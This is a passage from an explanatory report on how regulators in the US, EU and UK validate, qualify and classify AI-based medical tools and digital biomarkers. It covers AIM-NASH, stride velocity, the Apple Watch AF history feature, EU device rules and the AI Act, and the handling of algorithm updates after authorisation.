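AIM-NASH passed on all four features. It was clearly better on the two that pathologists find hardest, but made almost no difference for the other two, fat and fibrosis.

Without a pathologist, the program did about as well, with a kappa of 0.636 for fibrosis and 0.562 for ballooning. The pathologist's review therefore added little accuracy on ordinary slides. It is probably most useful for catching unusual ones, such as those with a blurred scan or signs of a second liver disease.

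The European Medicines Agency pointed out that comparing AIM-NASH with individual pathologists was not the most relevant test, because the tool is meant to replace a panel. PathAI then compared AIM-NASH with the combined scores of several pathologists. The tool did slightly worse, but within the margin of 0.1. PathAI now advertises it as accurate as a consensus of pathologists, a claim based on this exploratory analysis.

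The evidence for consistency is stronger. When three sites scanned the same slides, the program gave the same score 85% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature, while pairs of pathologists agreed on 45% to 70% of slides. Pathologists who used AIM-NASH also agreed almost perfectly with one another. But some of that agreement comes from the workflow, since they all start from the program's score and keep it unless their own differs by at least two points. They would therefore all keep a score that was wrong by one point.

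AIM-NASH's clearest weakness is in mild scarring. Pathologists using it agreed with the reference on only 34.7% of stage 1 samples, compared with 60.0% for those working by eye. Pathologists using AIM-NASH scored 77 of the 170 stage 1 samples as stage 2 or 3, the stages that many trials enrol. They also scored some stage 2 and 3 samples too low, so the total in those two stages was almost the same as in the reference (944 and 943). A trial that used AIM-NASH would therefore enrol about the same number of patients, but some would be different people.

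### Re-scored trials

PathAI also re-scored biopsies from completed trials with AIM-NASH. In a trial of the drug pegbelfermin, only the AIM-NASH scores showed a statistically significant effect. In a semaglutide trial, the AIM-NASH scores showed a clearer relation between dose and response than the original scores did, but a smaller benefit at the lower doses. The EMA found these results reassuring because the changes went in both directions.

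PathAI makes the bolder claim that WAYFIND, a trial of semaglutide and two other drugs in patients with cirrhosis, "would have met its primary endpoint" with AIM-NASH. The trial missed that endpoint when pathologists scored the biopsies by eye. More consistent scoring can reveal a real effect that random errors had hidden. But re-scoring also gives a failed trial a second chance to succeed by luck, and trials that succeeded by luck are not usually re-scored. The result is a good reason to run another trial with AIM-NASH chosen in advance, but weak evidence that the drugs work.

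### What the agencies did not qualify

The EMA did not qualify AIM-NASH to replace the pathologist or for use with other scanners. It also excluded using the tool to judge whether a patient has progressed to cirrhosis when that is the final outcome of a trial, because PathAI had not designed its studies to test this. The opinion applies only to the locked version of the program. PathAI states that the tool is not for diagnosing patients in either region.

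PathAI's *Biomarker Qualification Letter of Intent (LOI)* proposed the scores as a "Histologic-based Surrogate Endpoint" in its title. The agencies qualified a tool that helps a pathologist produce scores that trials were already using. Neither decision makes those scores a better predictor of how long patients live.

### Stride velocity in Duchenne muscular dystrophy

Unlike AIM-NASH, which is a new way to obtain an existing measure, stride velocity 95th centile is itself a new measure, so its developers also had to show that it reflected something that matters to patients. It is used in Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited disease that gradually destroys the muscles, mostly in boys. Doctors traditionally test how far a child can walk in six minutes, but the result depends on how hard the child tries that day.

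A wearable sensor records the child's strides in everyday life. If it records 10,000 strides, the 95th centile of stride speed is the speed that the fastest 500 exceed. This measure therefore reflects the child's best walking, as *Evidentiary basis of the first regulatory qualification* explains. A week of rain could greatly reduce the child's total steps but would probably have less effect on this speed.

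In April 2019 the European Medicines Agency (EMA) qualified stride velocity 95th centile only as a secondary endpoint (*Qualification opinion on stride velocity 95th centile as a secondary endpoint*, 2019). An article from TOPRA, a professional body for regulatory staff, attributes this limit to the lack of data from a large, long study of a treatment. In 2023 the agency also accepted the measure as a primary endpoint (*Qualification Opinion for Stride velocity 95th centile as primary endpoint*, 2023). According to the developer, SYSNAV Healthcare (2023), this use requires that patients be at least four years old and able to walk, that the trial aim to show that a drug is better than its comparator, and that established measures among the secondary endpoints support the result.

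*Stride Velocity 95th Centile Detects Decline in Ambulatory Function Over Shorter Intervals* (Rabbia et al., 2024) calls the measure a clinical outcome assessment, not a biomarker. Walking speed is part of how a patient functions, so a drug that preserves it arguably helps the patient directly, whereas a better biopsy score is a benefit only if it leads to better health later.

### The Apple Watch atrial fibrillation history

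The FDA has a separate programme for tools used in trials of medical devices. On 1 May 2024 it qualified Apple's Atrial Fibrillation History, the first digital health technology in that programme, according to the American College of Cardiology's *FDA Update* (2024). The feature estimates a person's atrial fibrillation burden, which is the share of time they spent in atrial fibrillation over the past week.

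The FDA had already cleared the feature for people aged 22 or older with diagnosed atrial fibrillation. The FDA's *Medical Device Development Tool (MDDT) Summary of Evidence and Basis of Qualification* relies on the same clinical study as that clearance but allows a much narrower use of the weekly estimates, as a secondary endpoint in trials of ablation devices, which destroy small areas of heart tissue to stop the abnormal rhythm. The estimates can't replace a trial's primary endpoint.

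In the study, 280 people wore the watch and an ECG patch. The watch overestimated atrial fibrillation burden by an average of 0.67 percentage points, with limits of agreement from −11.4 to 12.8 points. However, almost nine in ten participants had either no atrial fibrillation that week or had it more than 95% of the time, and only six had a burden between 33% and 95%. An ablation that helps without curing the patient may well leave a burden between the extremes, where there is little evidence of the watch's accuracy.

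The evidence is also thin for people who have already had an ablation, the group that a trial of ablation would need to measure. The study included 36 such people, and their upper limit of agreement was 15.4 points, just above Apple's maximum of 15. The FDA suggested that the small sample might explain this, and accepted the feature partly because its use in trials would produce more data. Accepting it on that basis is reasonable for a secondary endpoint but would not be for a primary one. The watch also does not identify other abnormal rhythms of the heart's upper chambers, which the FDA usually counts as treatment failures.

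### Why a validated biomarker is not a surrogate endpoint

A surrogate endpoint stands in for a direct measure of how patients feel, function or survive. A biomarker can be accurate and predict deaths yet still be a poor surrogate. For example, irregular heartbeats after a heart attack signal a higher risk of death, and doctors once gave drugs to suppress them. A large trial in the late 1980s found that some of these drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular beats.

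To show that a biomarker is a good surrogate, researchers have to compare many randomised trials and test whether the drugs that improve the biomarker most also help patients most. In this invented example, four drugs reduce scarring in the liver, and the last two columns give two possible sets of results for patients:

| Drug | Extra patients whose scarring improves | Fall in liver failure and deaths, good surrogate | Fall in liver failure and deaths, poor surrogate |
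|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 in 100 | 4% | 20% |
| B | 10 in 100 | 9% | 0% |
| C | 15 in 100 | 16% | 25% |
| D | 20 in 100 | 19% | 5% |

In both cases, patients whose scarring improves could live longer than other patients in the same trial, perhaps because they were healthier to begin with. Only in the first case could a company use a fifth drug's effect on scarring to predict its effect on survival. Statisticians fit a line through the trials:

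effect on patients' outcomes = a + b × effect on the biomarker

The closer the trials lie to the line, the better the surrogate. Four trials would be far too few, and the trials should test drugs that work in different ways, because a drug can also harm patients through a route the biomarker does not reflect. This evidence takes years to collect because each trial must continue until enough patients have become seriously ill or died.

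Accelerated approval requires only that the surrogate be reasonably likely to predict a benefit. The FDA's policy on MASH gives biopsy scores this role, as it did before AIM-NASH. Liver stiffness measured with a device called FibroScan, which avoids biopsies, has passed only the first of the three qualification stages. In September 2025 the FDA accepted a letter of intent to qualify this measure as a surrogate endpoint in MASH trials, according to ConsultantLive's *FDA Accepts FibroScan Letter of Intent for Surrogate Endpoint in MASH Trials* (2025).

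### Evidence for primary and exploratory endpoints

Most digital measures in trials are not qualified, so each sponsor has to justify its own choice. In its August 2026 paper, the FDA expects prospective validation with preset thresholds for the primary endpoint of a pivotal trial. For an exploratory endpoint, it accepts retrospective data or "bridging" evidence, which links the measure to one already validated. An error in a primary endpoint could lead to the approval of a useless drug, while an exploratory result only suggests what to study next.

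A study can be partly prospective and partly retrospective. For AIM-NASH, PathAI used stored biopsies from finished trials, but pathologists scored them again under a plan written beforehand. In the PathAI presentation *AI based pathology tools improve clinical evidence*, Wack calls these "prospectively read cases" from retrospective datasets. This design is sound for biopsies because they can be scored again years later. It would not work for a wearable sensor if the open question is whether patients will wear it correctly.

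Regulators also do not treat thresholds set in advance as absolute. PathAI required the whole confidence interval for its coloured overlays' success rate to be above 85% for each feature. The overlays identified ballooning 87% of the time, but the interval began at 83%. The EMA noted that the study had formally failed but accepted the tool because pathologists disagree about ballooning and the overlays are only an aid. The FDA was similarly flexible about Apple's limit of 15 points. Even a missed threshold is useful, because the developer must report the failure and the regulator must explain why it does not matter.

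### The draft framework for AI credibility

In January 2025 the FDA published draft guidance on AI models that produce evidence for decisions about drugs. It proposes seven steps:

1. Define the question that the model will help answer.
2. Define the model's context of use.
3. Assess the risk of relying on the model.
4. Plan how to establish that its output is credible for that use.
5. Carry out the plan.
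6. Record the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is good enough for the context of use.

The risk in the third step depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The risk is high, for instance, if a model's output alone determines which trial participants can go home without monitoring after taking a dangerous drug. Having a doctor examine each participant as well would lower the model's influence and therefore the risk.

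A human check lowers the risk only if it can change the result. With AIM-NASH, a pathologist reviews every slide, but the final scores were about as accurate as the model's scores alone. A sponsor that uses AIM-NASH for a primary endpoint should therefore treat the model's influence as high.

If a model is not good enough, the sponsor can add other evidence, test the model more rigorously, change it, or narrow its use. The draft does not set a minimum accuracy, so sponsors need to agree on their plans with the agency early. In August 2026 the FDA still called the framework "proposed" and the guidance a draft. It suggested only that developers of AI-based measures "might consider" such an assessment.

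## Rules in the European Union and the United Kingdom

The EMA's opinion on AIM-NASH covers only its use in drug trials. To sell such a program to EU hospitals for diagnosing patients, a manufacturer needs a CE mark. The manufacturer, not an EU agency, puts the mark on the product once it meets the legal requirements. For nearly all diagnostic software, the manufacturer must first get a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that checks devices.

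Two EU laws from 2017 set the main requirements. The Medical Device Regulation (MDR) covers most devices, and the In Vitro Diagnostic Regulation (IVDR) covers tests on specimens such as blood and tissue. The AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence, will add duties in 2028.

### Rule 11

The MDR has four risk classes: I (lowest), IIa, IIb and III (highest). Under its Rule 11, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally in class IIa. It is in class IIb if such a decision could cause surgery or a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. Software that monitors the body is in class IIa, or IIb if a change in a vital sign could mean immediate danger. All other medical software is in class I.

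Read literally, this is very strict, because almost any wrong diagnosis could contribute to a death. The Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2025) gives a milder reading. The group consists of representatives of all member states, and its guidance is not legally binding. As RAPS's *Classifying software under MDR, IVDR* explains, the guidance combines the importance of the software's information with the state of the patient:

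| What the software's output does | Non-serious condition | Serious condition | Critical condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the diagnosis or determines treatment | IIa | IIb | III |
| Guides the next step in care | IIa | IIa | IIb |
| Gives background information | IIa | IIa | IIa |

If several rules apply, the strictest one determines the class. For example, software that controls a scanner normally shares the scanner's class, but under the guidance it goes into class III if it also diagnoses cancer.

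The table does not include class I, although some companies have put their software in that class. Companies have a strong incentive to claim class I because they can then certify the product themselves. OpenRegulatory, a consultancy, wrote in its newsletter that the position on class I software was still "a mess" when the group revised its guidance in 2025.

### Tissue images and laboratory values

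Software falls under the MDR or the IVDR depending on where its data come from. For example, according to RAPath's online guide *Software as a Medical Device (SaMD)*, a program that looks for lung nodules on CT scans falls under the MDR, while one that looks for signs of blood cancer in a blood count falls under the IVDR.

Software that analyses images can fall under either the MDR or the IVDR, depending on whether the images show the body or a sample taken from it. CaRi-Heart belongs under the MDR because it analyses CT scans of the body. AIM-NASH analyses biopsies, so a version for diagnosing patients would belong under the IVDR. If a program uses both kinds of data, the regulation that applies under the guidance depends on which kind contributes most to the program's purpose. A sepsis model that combines heart rate with blood tests could therefore move from one regulation to the other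 when its maker changes the inputs.

The IVDR has its own classes, from A (lowest) to D. Software for diagnosing cancer from a specimen is in class C.

### Classifying an ECG program

Suppose a company wants to sell a program in the EU that searches ECGs for signs of a low ejection fraction and suggests an echocardiogram. It would classify the program in four steps:

1. The program is a medical device, because it analyses a patient's data for a medical purpose. Software that only stored or forwarded the ECG would not be one.
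2. The MDR applies, because the electrodes measure voltage on the body and there is no specimen.
3. The flag informs a diagnostic decision, so the first part of Rule 11 applies. The part on monitoring never leads to class III, but Simmons & Simmons' *Software under the medical devices regulations* notes that the guidance reserves it for software that only monitors. The company can't use it by calling its program a monitor.
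4. The flag guides the next step in care, so the middle row of the table applies. The program is in class IIa if a low ejection fraction counts as a serious condition, and in class IIb if it counts as a critical one.

The wording of Rule 11 favours class IIb because a missed case can delay treatment for heart failure, and the patient's health may seriously deteriorate as a result. A company that chooses class IIa will probably have to defend that choice. If the company claimed that the program itself diagnosed heart failure, the class would be IIb or III. The company needs a notified body in every case.

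### Three questions about evidence

EU guidance from 2020 divides the clinical evidence for software into three questions, which cover the same ground as V3 but divide it differently:

| EU term | Question for the ECG program | Corresponding checks |
|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association | Is the program's output related to a low ejection fraction? | The first part of clinical validation |
| Technical performance | Does the program turn recordings into its intended output accurately and reliably? | Verification and analytical validation |
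| Clinical performance | How well does the result identify the condition in the intended patients? | The rest of clinical validation, including external validation |

Under the IVDR, the same three are called scientific validity, analytical performance and clinical performance.

A company can sometimes answer the first question from published research if its program measures a known feature, such as the QT interval. This approach works badly for a model trained end to end, because studies of how a weak heart changes the ECG are not evidence about the model's score. The company needs data on that score, and will usually have to use the same data to answer the third question.

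Answering the three questions does not require proof that patients live longer or feel better. The MDR requires a clinical investigation for class III devices, with some exceptions, but for diagnostic software, accurate information can count as the benefit.

### What a notified body does

Member states appoint and supervise notified bodies. Most are private companies, and the manufacturer chooses one and pays its fees. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and reviews the technical file, including the clinical evidence. It reviews the file for every class III device, but can review a sample of the manufacturer's devices in classes IIa and IIb. It then issues a certificate that lasts for up to five years, and audits the manufacturer again at least once a year.

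The MDR has no equivalent of the FDA's special controls for Viz HCM, such as the three-site rule. The manufacturer has to justify how much evidence is enough, and the notified body has to agree. A good notified body may ask for more than the FDA would. But two notified bodies could reach different decisions about similar programs, and a company can take its next product to the one it expects to be more lenient.

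### When the AI Act applies

According to Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, medical AI is high-risk under the AI Act if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and the device needs a third-party assessment under the MDR or IVDR. The ECG program meets both conditions, so its class under Rule 11 also determines its status under the AI Act.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude AI that serves only purposes such as convenience or efficiency. An AI feature that fills in forms on an ECG machine may therefore be exempt from the high-risk duties, but the ECG program is not, because it is a device in its own right.

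The four duties most relevant to a biomarker overlap with the MDR to different degrees:

| Duty | What it means for the ECG program | What the MDR already requires |
|---|---|---|
| Data governance | The training and test data must be relevant and representative, and the company must check them for bias | Evidence for the intended patients, but no specific rules on training data |
| Human oversight | Doctors must be able to understand the program's limits and overrule it | A design that reduces mistakes by users |
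| Logging | The program must record events automatically so that people can trace faults later | No general equivalent |
| Accuracy | The company must state the program's accuracy in the instructions and keep it consistent | Largely the same |

The AI Act's duties for medical devices begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Duties for the uses of AI that the Act lists separately, such as hiring and emergency patient triage, begin on 2 December 2027, so triage software may have to comply by that earlier date.

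Notified bodies may not be ready even by 2028. Those already appointed under the MDR or IVDR can assess high-risk AI, under certain conditions, for 18 months from the Omnibus's entry into force. That period ends in January 2028, about six months before the duties for devices begin, so these bodies will need a separate appointment under the AI Act by then. The Omnibus lets them apply for both appointments together where the device rules provide for a single application.

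The two laws also lack up-to-date joint guidance. The Medical Device Coordination Group and the EU's AI Board published a first set of questions and answers, MDCG 2025-6, in 2025, but it predates the Omnibus and does not cover the changes the Omnibus made. In May 2026 the law firm Taylor Wessing was still advising companies to watch for further guidance and for technical standards, which are late.

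### Whether two regimes add safety or cost

The device industry wants AI requirements to apply only through the device regulations. *Smarter regulation, not deregulation*, from the trade association MedTech Europe, gives the example of software that helps pathologists detect cancer. The software's maker already has to demonstrate clinical validity and monitor the product after sale, and MedTech Europe argues that a separate pathway for the AI would duplicate this work without adding "a single meaningful patient safety check".

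Health Action International, a non-profit that campaigns on access to medicines, argues in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that under the industry's plan, medical AI would still be labelled high-risk, but the duties that give the label its meaning would no longer apply. The organisation also doubts that copying the AI Act's requirements into the device regulations would close the gap.

The AI Act and the device regulation both require risk management, technical documentation and monitoring after sale. Doing these twice would not protect anyone further, so MedTech Europe is right about much of the overlap. But it exaggerates how separate the two processes are. Under the Omnibus, a company whose device falls under both laws follows the device regulation's assessment procedure and can include the AI Act's requirements in its existing quality system. The Commission can also decide that an AI Act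 duty does not apply if the device rules provide equal protection.

The rules on training data and logging add duties that the MDR lacks. Many published models fail because their training data were unrepresentative or confounded, and a hospital can't investigate a run of missed cases if the software kept no record of them. Neither side has evidence on how many errors these duties would prevent or what they would cost. It would be sensible to keep the duties and have one notified body check all the requirements together. Which law contains them matters less, as long as one of the two always does.

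The Parliament supported the industry's plan during the Omnibus negotiations, but MedTech Europe reports that the member states' preference for parallel requirements prevailed.

### The proposed reform of the device regulations

The dispute now concerns another bill, which the European Commission proposed on 16 December 2025 to simplify the MDR and IVDR. An evaluation had found that the two regulations caused unnecessary costs and administrative bottlenecks (Amand-Eeckhout, 2026, *Medical devices*). According to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*, the proposal would relax the classification of some devices and end the fixed five-year cycle for renewing certificates.

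It would also move both device regulations to a different part of the AI Act's annex. The law firm Osborne Clarke explains that the high-risk requirements would then no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Commission would have to write corresponding requirements into the device rules, and patients would be less protected if it did so late or incompletely.

The Parliament's public health committee voted on the bill on 3 December 2026 and largely kept the Commission's text, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament's public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. The same day, the TÜV-Verband, an association of German testing organisations, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Some of its members are notified bodies and earn money from those checks, but the association's *Medizinprodukte* proposes lighter checks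 for manufacturers with a proven record of quality, which would also reduce those members' work. The member states adopted their own position on 8 December.

The Parliament and the member states still have to agree on a final text before the reform becomes law. Until they do, companies have to prepare for both the current rules and the proposed ones.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain left the EU before the MDR took effect, so its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow older EU directives and have no Rule 11. Much software that would need a notified body in the EU can be in class I in Great Britain. For example, the maker of the ECG program could argue that it belongs in class I because its flag only suggests a scan and does not allow a direct diagnosis. The maker of a class I product declares for itself that the product meets the rules and registers it with the Medicines and Healthcare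 products Regulatory Agency (MHRA). Products in higher classes need a certificate from an approved body, the British equivalent of a notified body.

Great Britain also accepts devices with a CE mark, and Northern Ireland follows the EU's device rules. The UK has no equivalent of the AI Act. Since June 2025, manufacturers in Great Britain have had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale.

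The MHRA is using a test programme, the AI Airlock, to find out where the old rules do not suit AI. Companies bring a product and a regulatory problem, and work through the problem with the agency. The pilot ran from April 2024 to March 2025 with four case studies (MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025)). A second phase, with seven technologies, ended in March 2026 (MHRA's *Advancing AI regulation in healthcare* (2026)). Participants include Panakeia, which develops software that infers molecular biomarkers of cancer from images of tissue (MHRA's *How the AI Airlock is charting a path for regulating AI* (2025)).

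Hospital Management's *MHRA AI medical device programme* reports the Airlock pilot's finding that manufacturers need to keep monitoring AI devices after launch, both for changes in performance and for users who rely on them too much. The pilot also found that devices based on generative AI can start to act outside their intended purpose unless they are restrained. For example, a tool for writing up a consultation might begin to suggest diagnoses, which would change its legal status. These findings come from a few selected products, so they are more useful for identifying problems than for estimating how common those problems are. The pilot's reports are not formal guidance.

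The findings also go to a National Commission that the MHRA launched in September 2025 to advise it on a new framework for AI in healthcare, which the agency then planned to publish in 2026. The charity Patient Safety Learning reports that the Commission drew ten findings from polling, surveys and a public call for evidence, the first being that regulation should be proportionate. These findings do not change the law. If Great Britain adopts a rule like Rule 11, many products now in class I will need an outside assessment for the first time.

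### What the public can read

An outsider can learn much more about a typical ECG program in the United States than in the EU. The FDA's published files, such as the one on Viz HCM, are incomplete, but they let doctors and researchers check a company's claims.

In the EU, the technical file and the notified body's review are normally confidential. The MDR requires a public summary of safety and clinical performance only for implants and class III devices. If Viz HCM were in class IIa or IIb, its maker would not have to publish the program's weak result in Salem. The IVDR requires a summary for classes C and D, so the public can expect one for a program that diagnoses cancer from tissue slides but not for one that searches ECGs for heart failure.

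The AI Act will not give the public access to test results for these devices. Its public database is for uses that the Act lists separately, and the accuracy figures it requires go into the instructions for hospitals. The MHRA's public register names devices and their manufacturers but gives no test results. British readers can often learn more from NICE, which published its assessment of CaRi-Heart, but NICE reviews only selected products.

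## Changes to the algorithm after authorisation

A published validation result applies to one version of a program, tested with the patients and equipment of the time. A patient's result can later change without any change in the patient's body, for example because the company has retrained its model or the hospital has bought new ECG machines.

### Changed models and changed surroundings

Retraining changes a model's parameters, so the new version can give the same recording a different score. Even if the model is locked, the same heartbeat can produce a different recording when the watch's hardware or software changes. A new watch may have a different optical sensor, and an operating system update may change how the watch samples or filters the signal.

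Hospitals also change whom they test. Suppose a hospital uses a low-ejection-fraction program with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83%, and 11% of the patients it tests have the condition. The program flags about 25% of all patients tested, and 38% of the flags are correct. The hospital then starts running the program on every admission, and prevalence among the patients tested falls to 3%. Even if sensitivity and specificity stay the same, the program now flags 19% of patients, and only 14% of the flags are correct.

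Stored recordings help find the cause of a change in scores. If a recording from last year gets a different score today, the software has changed. If it gets the same score but new recordings from stable patients score differently, the equipment is the more likely cause.

### What a change control plan contains

According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and assumes it will stay largely the same. A company that makes a significant change normally has to submit the device again. A law passed in December 2022 allows an exception for changes that the FDA has authorised in advance, in a predetermined change control plan.

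The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI devices is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), which applies to the 510(k), De Novo and premarket approval routes. The FDA's 2024 version describes the three parts of a plan in detail. The example in this table expands on one of the FDA's examples, an intensive care monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable.

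| Part of the plan | What the company sets out | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, how often it will happen, and whether every hospital will get it | Retraining on more data to reduce false alarms |
| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests and pass marks, and how the company will release and monitor the update | Significantly fewer false alarms, with sensitivity no more than a set margin below the original's |
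| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and combined with the others | Whether the quieter monitor misses more emergencies in some groups of patients |

The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. If the retrained monitor can predict instability before it begins, the company needs a new submission to make that claim. A plan could let a program that analyses skin lesions run on more smartphones if their cameras meet a stated minimum. That plan would not cover a heat-sensing camera it never mentioned, or a version for patients instead of doctors.

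The company also has to follow its own protocol. If it planned to check diagnoses one way but has to use another, it will probably need a new submission. If an update fails its tests because of the change itself, the company should record the failure and not release the update.

The FDA is willing to consider plans for software that updates itself automatically, or that differs from one hospital to another. It suggests that companies limit what automatic updates can change. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) reports that the August 2025 guidance also covers labelling, quality systems and the changes that still need a submission.

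Other countries may also write rules on predetermined change control plans. In August 2026 the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) published *Essential Principles and Content of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, which sets out principles for agencies that want to write their own rules, according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*. The document does not authorise any company's plan, so a company selling in several countries still needs to check what each one allows.

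### Caption Health's plan

Caption Health's AutoEF software estimates ejection fraction from ultrasound images. The FDA had already cleared the software when the company asked to add a change control plan in September 2022. The plan was the only new component, so the company provided no new performance tests, according to the FDA's decision summary (DEN220063). The plan covers four kinds of change: training on more data, adding ultrasound views, improving how the software runs its core algorithms, and making the software faster.

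The original test compared AutoEF with expert measurements in 186 patients from three US institutions. The root mean square deviation, a measure of typical error that gives extra weight to large errors, was 7.2 percentage points of ejection fraction (95% confidence interval 6.6 to 7.7). Under the plan, updated versions must stay within 9.2 points, the same limit the original had to meet.

This limit allows an update to be worse than the version it replaces. Suppose AutoEF's errors average zero, and a retrained version reads 4 points higher for every patient. The typical error would rise only to about 8.2 points, still within the limit. But a patient whose reading was 38% would now get 42%, and might no longer qualify for drugs that doctors give at 40% or less. The plan's other criteria, which the FDA did not publish, may rule out such a shift.

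The plan also requires a minimum share of new data in the test sets and limits how many times the company can use a test set for the same purpose. The FDA did not publish either number.

Reusing a test set inflates results because developers keep the version that does best on it, and some of that success is luck. Suppose a company trains 20 versions, each with a true sensitivity of 85%, and tests them all on the same 200 people with the disease. If the versions' errors were unrelated, the best one would appear to have a sensitivity of nearly 90%. Real versions share many errors, so the inflation would be smaller, but the chosen version would still be no better than the others on new patients. Developers may also look at which test patients a version missed and adjust the next version to detect them.

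Adding new cases reduces this problem but can also hide it. If 30% of the cases are new, and the program detects 84% of those and 90% of the old ones, its overall sensitivity is 88%. A company should therefore report the results for new cases separately.

On 17 June 2026 the FDA added AutoEF's device type to the code of regulations through an order in the Federal Register, *Medical Devices; Radiology Devices; Classification of the Radiological Machine Learning-Based Quantitative Imaging* (2026). The classification had already applied since February 2023. Later products of this type still need a 510(k). Their makers have to document planned changes and the methods for testing them, assess the risks, and include a version history in the labelling.

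The test data must be independent of the training data, but the order does not limit reuse of the test data or require a minimum share of new data. A competitor's plan could therefore omit these two safeguards, which are among the best in Caption Health's plan, unless an FDA reviewer asked for them.

A competitor that names AutoEF as its predicate has to compare its product with the version the FDA authorised, as it was before any changes under the plan. This prevents a poor update from lowering the standard for other companies. Competitors also do not have to match any improvements, at least until the FDA clears the updated version in a later submission.

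### Bridging studies

A bridging study links the results of two versions by running both on the same recordings. None of the differences can then come from the patients or the sensor. In this invented example, a company runs the old and new versions of an ECG program on 1,000 stored recordings:

| Old version | New version | Patients with the condition | Patients without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | Flag | 78 | 110 |
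| Flag | No flag | 8 | 43 |
| No flag | Flag | 8 | 43 |
| No flag | No flag | 6 | 704 |

The two versions give different results for 102 of the 1,000 patients, although both have a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 83%. A company that reported only sensitivity and specificity could therefore say that nothing had changed. Doctors who repeat a test after the update need to know that about one patient in ten may switch between positive and negative solely because the algorithm changed.

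The company also has to check the threshold. A threshold of 0.30 might flag 25% of patients in the old version but 32% in the new one. The company can choose a new threshold, but should choose it using other recordings and then test it on these.

For a program that reports probabilities, the company should compare the calibration curves of both versions. An update that raises a patient's estimated risk from 18% to 22% moves the patient past a treatment threshold of 20%, even though the patient is no sicker. For a measurement such as ejection fraction, the bias and limits of agreement between versions are more useful.

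Both the old and new versions of the algorithm need to be compared with the reference standard, because they could agree with each other and both be wrong. Small shifts can add up over successive versions, so the FDA recommends comparing each new version with the original and the most recent previous one.

Stored recordings cannot show the effect of a new sensor because they came from the old one. Measuring that effect requires volunteers to wear both sensors at once.

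### Version records in trials and long-term care

Suppose researchers give a heart failure drug to 100 patients and use an algorithm to measure their ejection fraction at the start and after a year. If an update to the algorithm between the two measurements adds 4 percentage points to every reading, a drug with no effect will appear to raise ejection fraction by 4 points.

A randomised comparison group solves this problem only if the update shifts everyone's readings equally, so that both groups gain 4 points. If the new version gives higher readings only for hearts with an ejection fraction above 40%, and the drug moves some patients above that level, the update will exaggerate the drug's effect.

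Trial sponsors can avoid this by using one version throughout. They can also keep the raw recordings and analyse them all with the same version at the end, which works even if a device updates itself without warning. A sponsor that saved only the final readings could not correct them.

Clinics and trials may need different policies on updates. Caption Health intended to have a single version of its software in use across the United States, and asks all its customers to upgrade when a new one comes out. This makes it easier for hospitals to compare readings, but a trial that started on the old version would need an exception.

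Doctors who follow a patient for years have a similar problem. If a woman's ejection fraction was 44% in 2024 and 39% in 2026, her doctor needs to know whether the same software produced both numbers. Her record should include the software version, the recording device and, for a wearable, its operating system. For a yes-or-no flag, it should also include the threshold.

The FDA asks companies to consider how they will display the software version alongside results. It also asks whether they will rerun earlier patients' data on an updated model and tell doctors and patients about differences that matter. Rerunning the 2024 images on the 2026 software would settle the question in this woman's case, if the hospital had kept the images.

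### Monitoring after launch

The quickest check is for input drift, a change in the data that the model receives. A hospital can track its patients' ages, the makes of its ECG machines and the share of recordings that the software rejects, and compare them with the data from the validation study. This does not require diagnoses, so the hospital can detect drift within days. But some drift is harmless, and a model can become less accurate without input drift, for example if doctors begin to treat the disease differently.

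Alert rates are just as easy to track. If a program normally flags 25% of patients and a hospital records 1,000 ECGs a week, the weekly number of flags will usually fall between about 223 and 277 through chance variation. A week with 190 flags needs an explanation. The hospital may be testing healthier people, as in the earlier example, or a new machine may be weakening the signal, and the alert rate alone is not enough to determine which.

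To measure accuracy, the hospital needs diagnoses for flagged patients and for some unflagged ones. Doctors rarely send unflagged patients for an echocardiogram, so most missed cases go undetected. With the program above and a prevalence of 11%, about 2% of unflagged patients have a low ejection fraction. Scanning a random 1,000 of them would be expensive and find only about 20 cases, but scanning a random sample is the only direct way to estimate how many cases the program misses.

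If the predicted risks no longer match what happens to patients, the company can recalibrate them. Recalibration changes the device's output, so the change control plan may need to cover it.

Outcomes are harder to interpret when an alert leads to treatment, because successful treatment can make a correct alert look like a false alarm. Suppose 100 patients on a ward would deteriorate without extra care. A program flags 80 of them, along with 120 others, and prompt treatment prevents deterioration in half of the 80. Sixty patients then deteriorate, of whom the program flagged 40 and missed 20. Its apparent sensitivity falls from 80% to 67%, and its apparent positive predictive value falls from 40% to 20%.

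Retraining on these outcomes could make the program worse. The 40 patients whom treatment saved would count as false alarms, so the new model would learn to give lower scores to people like them. Their doctors might then get no warning, and more patients would deteriorate.

Hospitals can avoid the problem by withholding alerts for a random group of patients, but this is hard to justify once there is good evidence that the alerts save lives. Researchers can also adjust statistically for treatment, but this depends on knowing why doctors treated some patients and not others. The problem is smaller for programs that detect existing disease. For example, an echocardiogram done soon after a program flags a patient can confirm a low ejection fraction before any drug has had time to change it.

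For devices with a change control plan, the FDA recommends that companies monitor safety and performance as they make changes. It also recommends that they explain how they would detect a decline in either among particular groups of patients, and whether they could return devices to an earlier version.

### Locked or regularly updated

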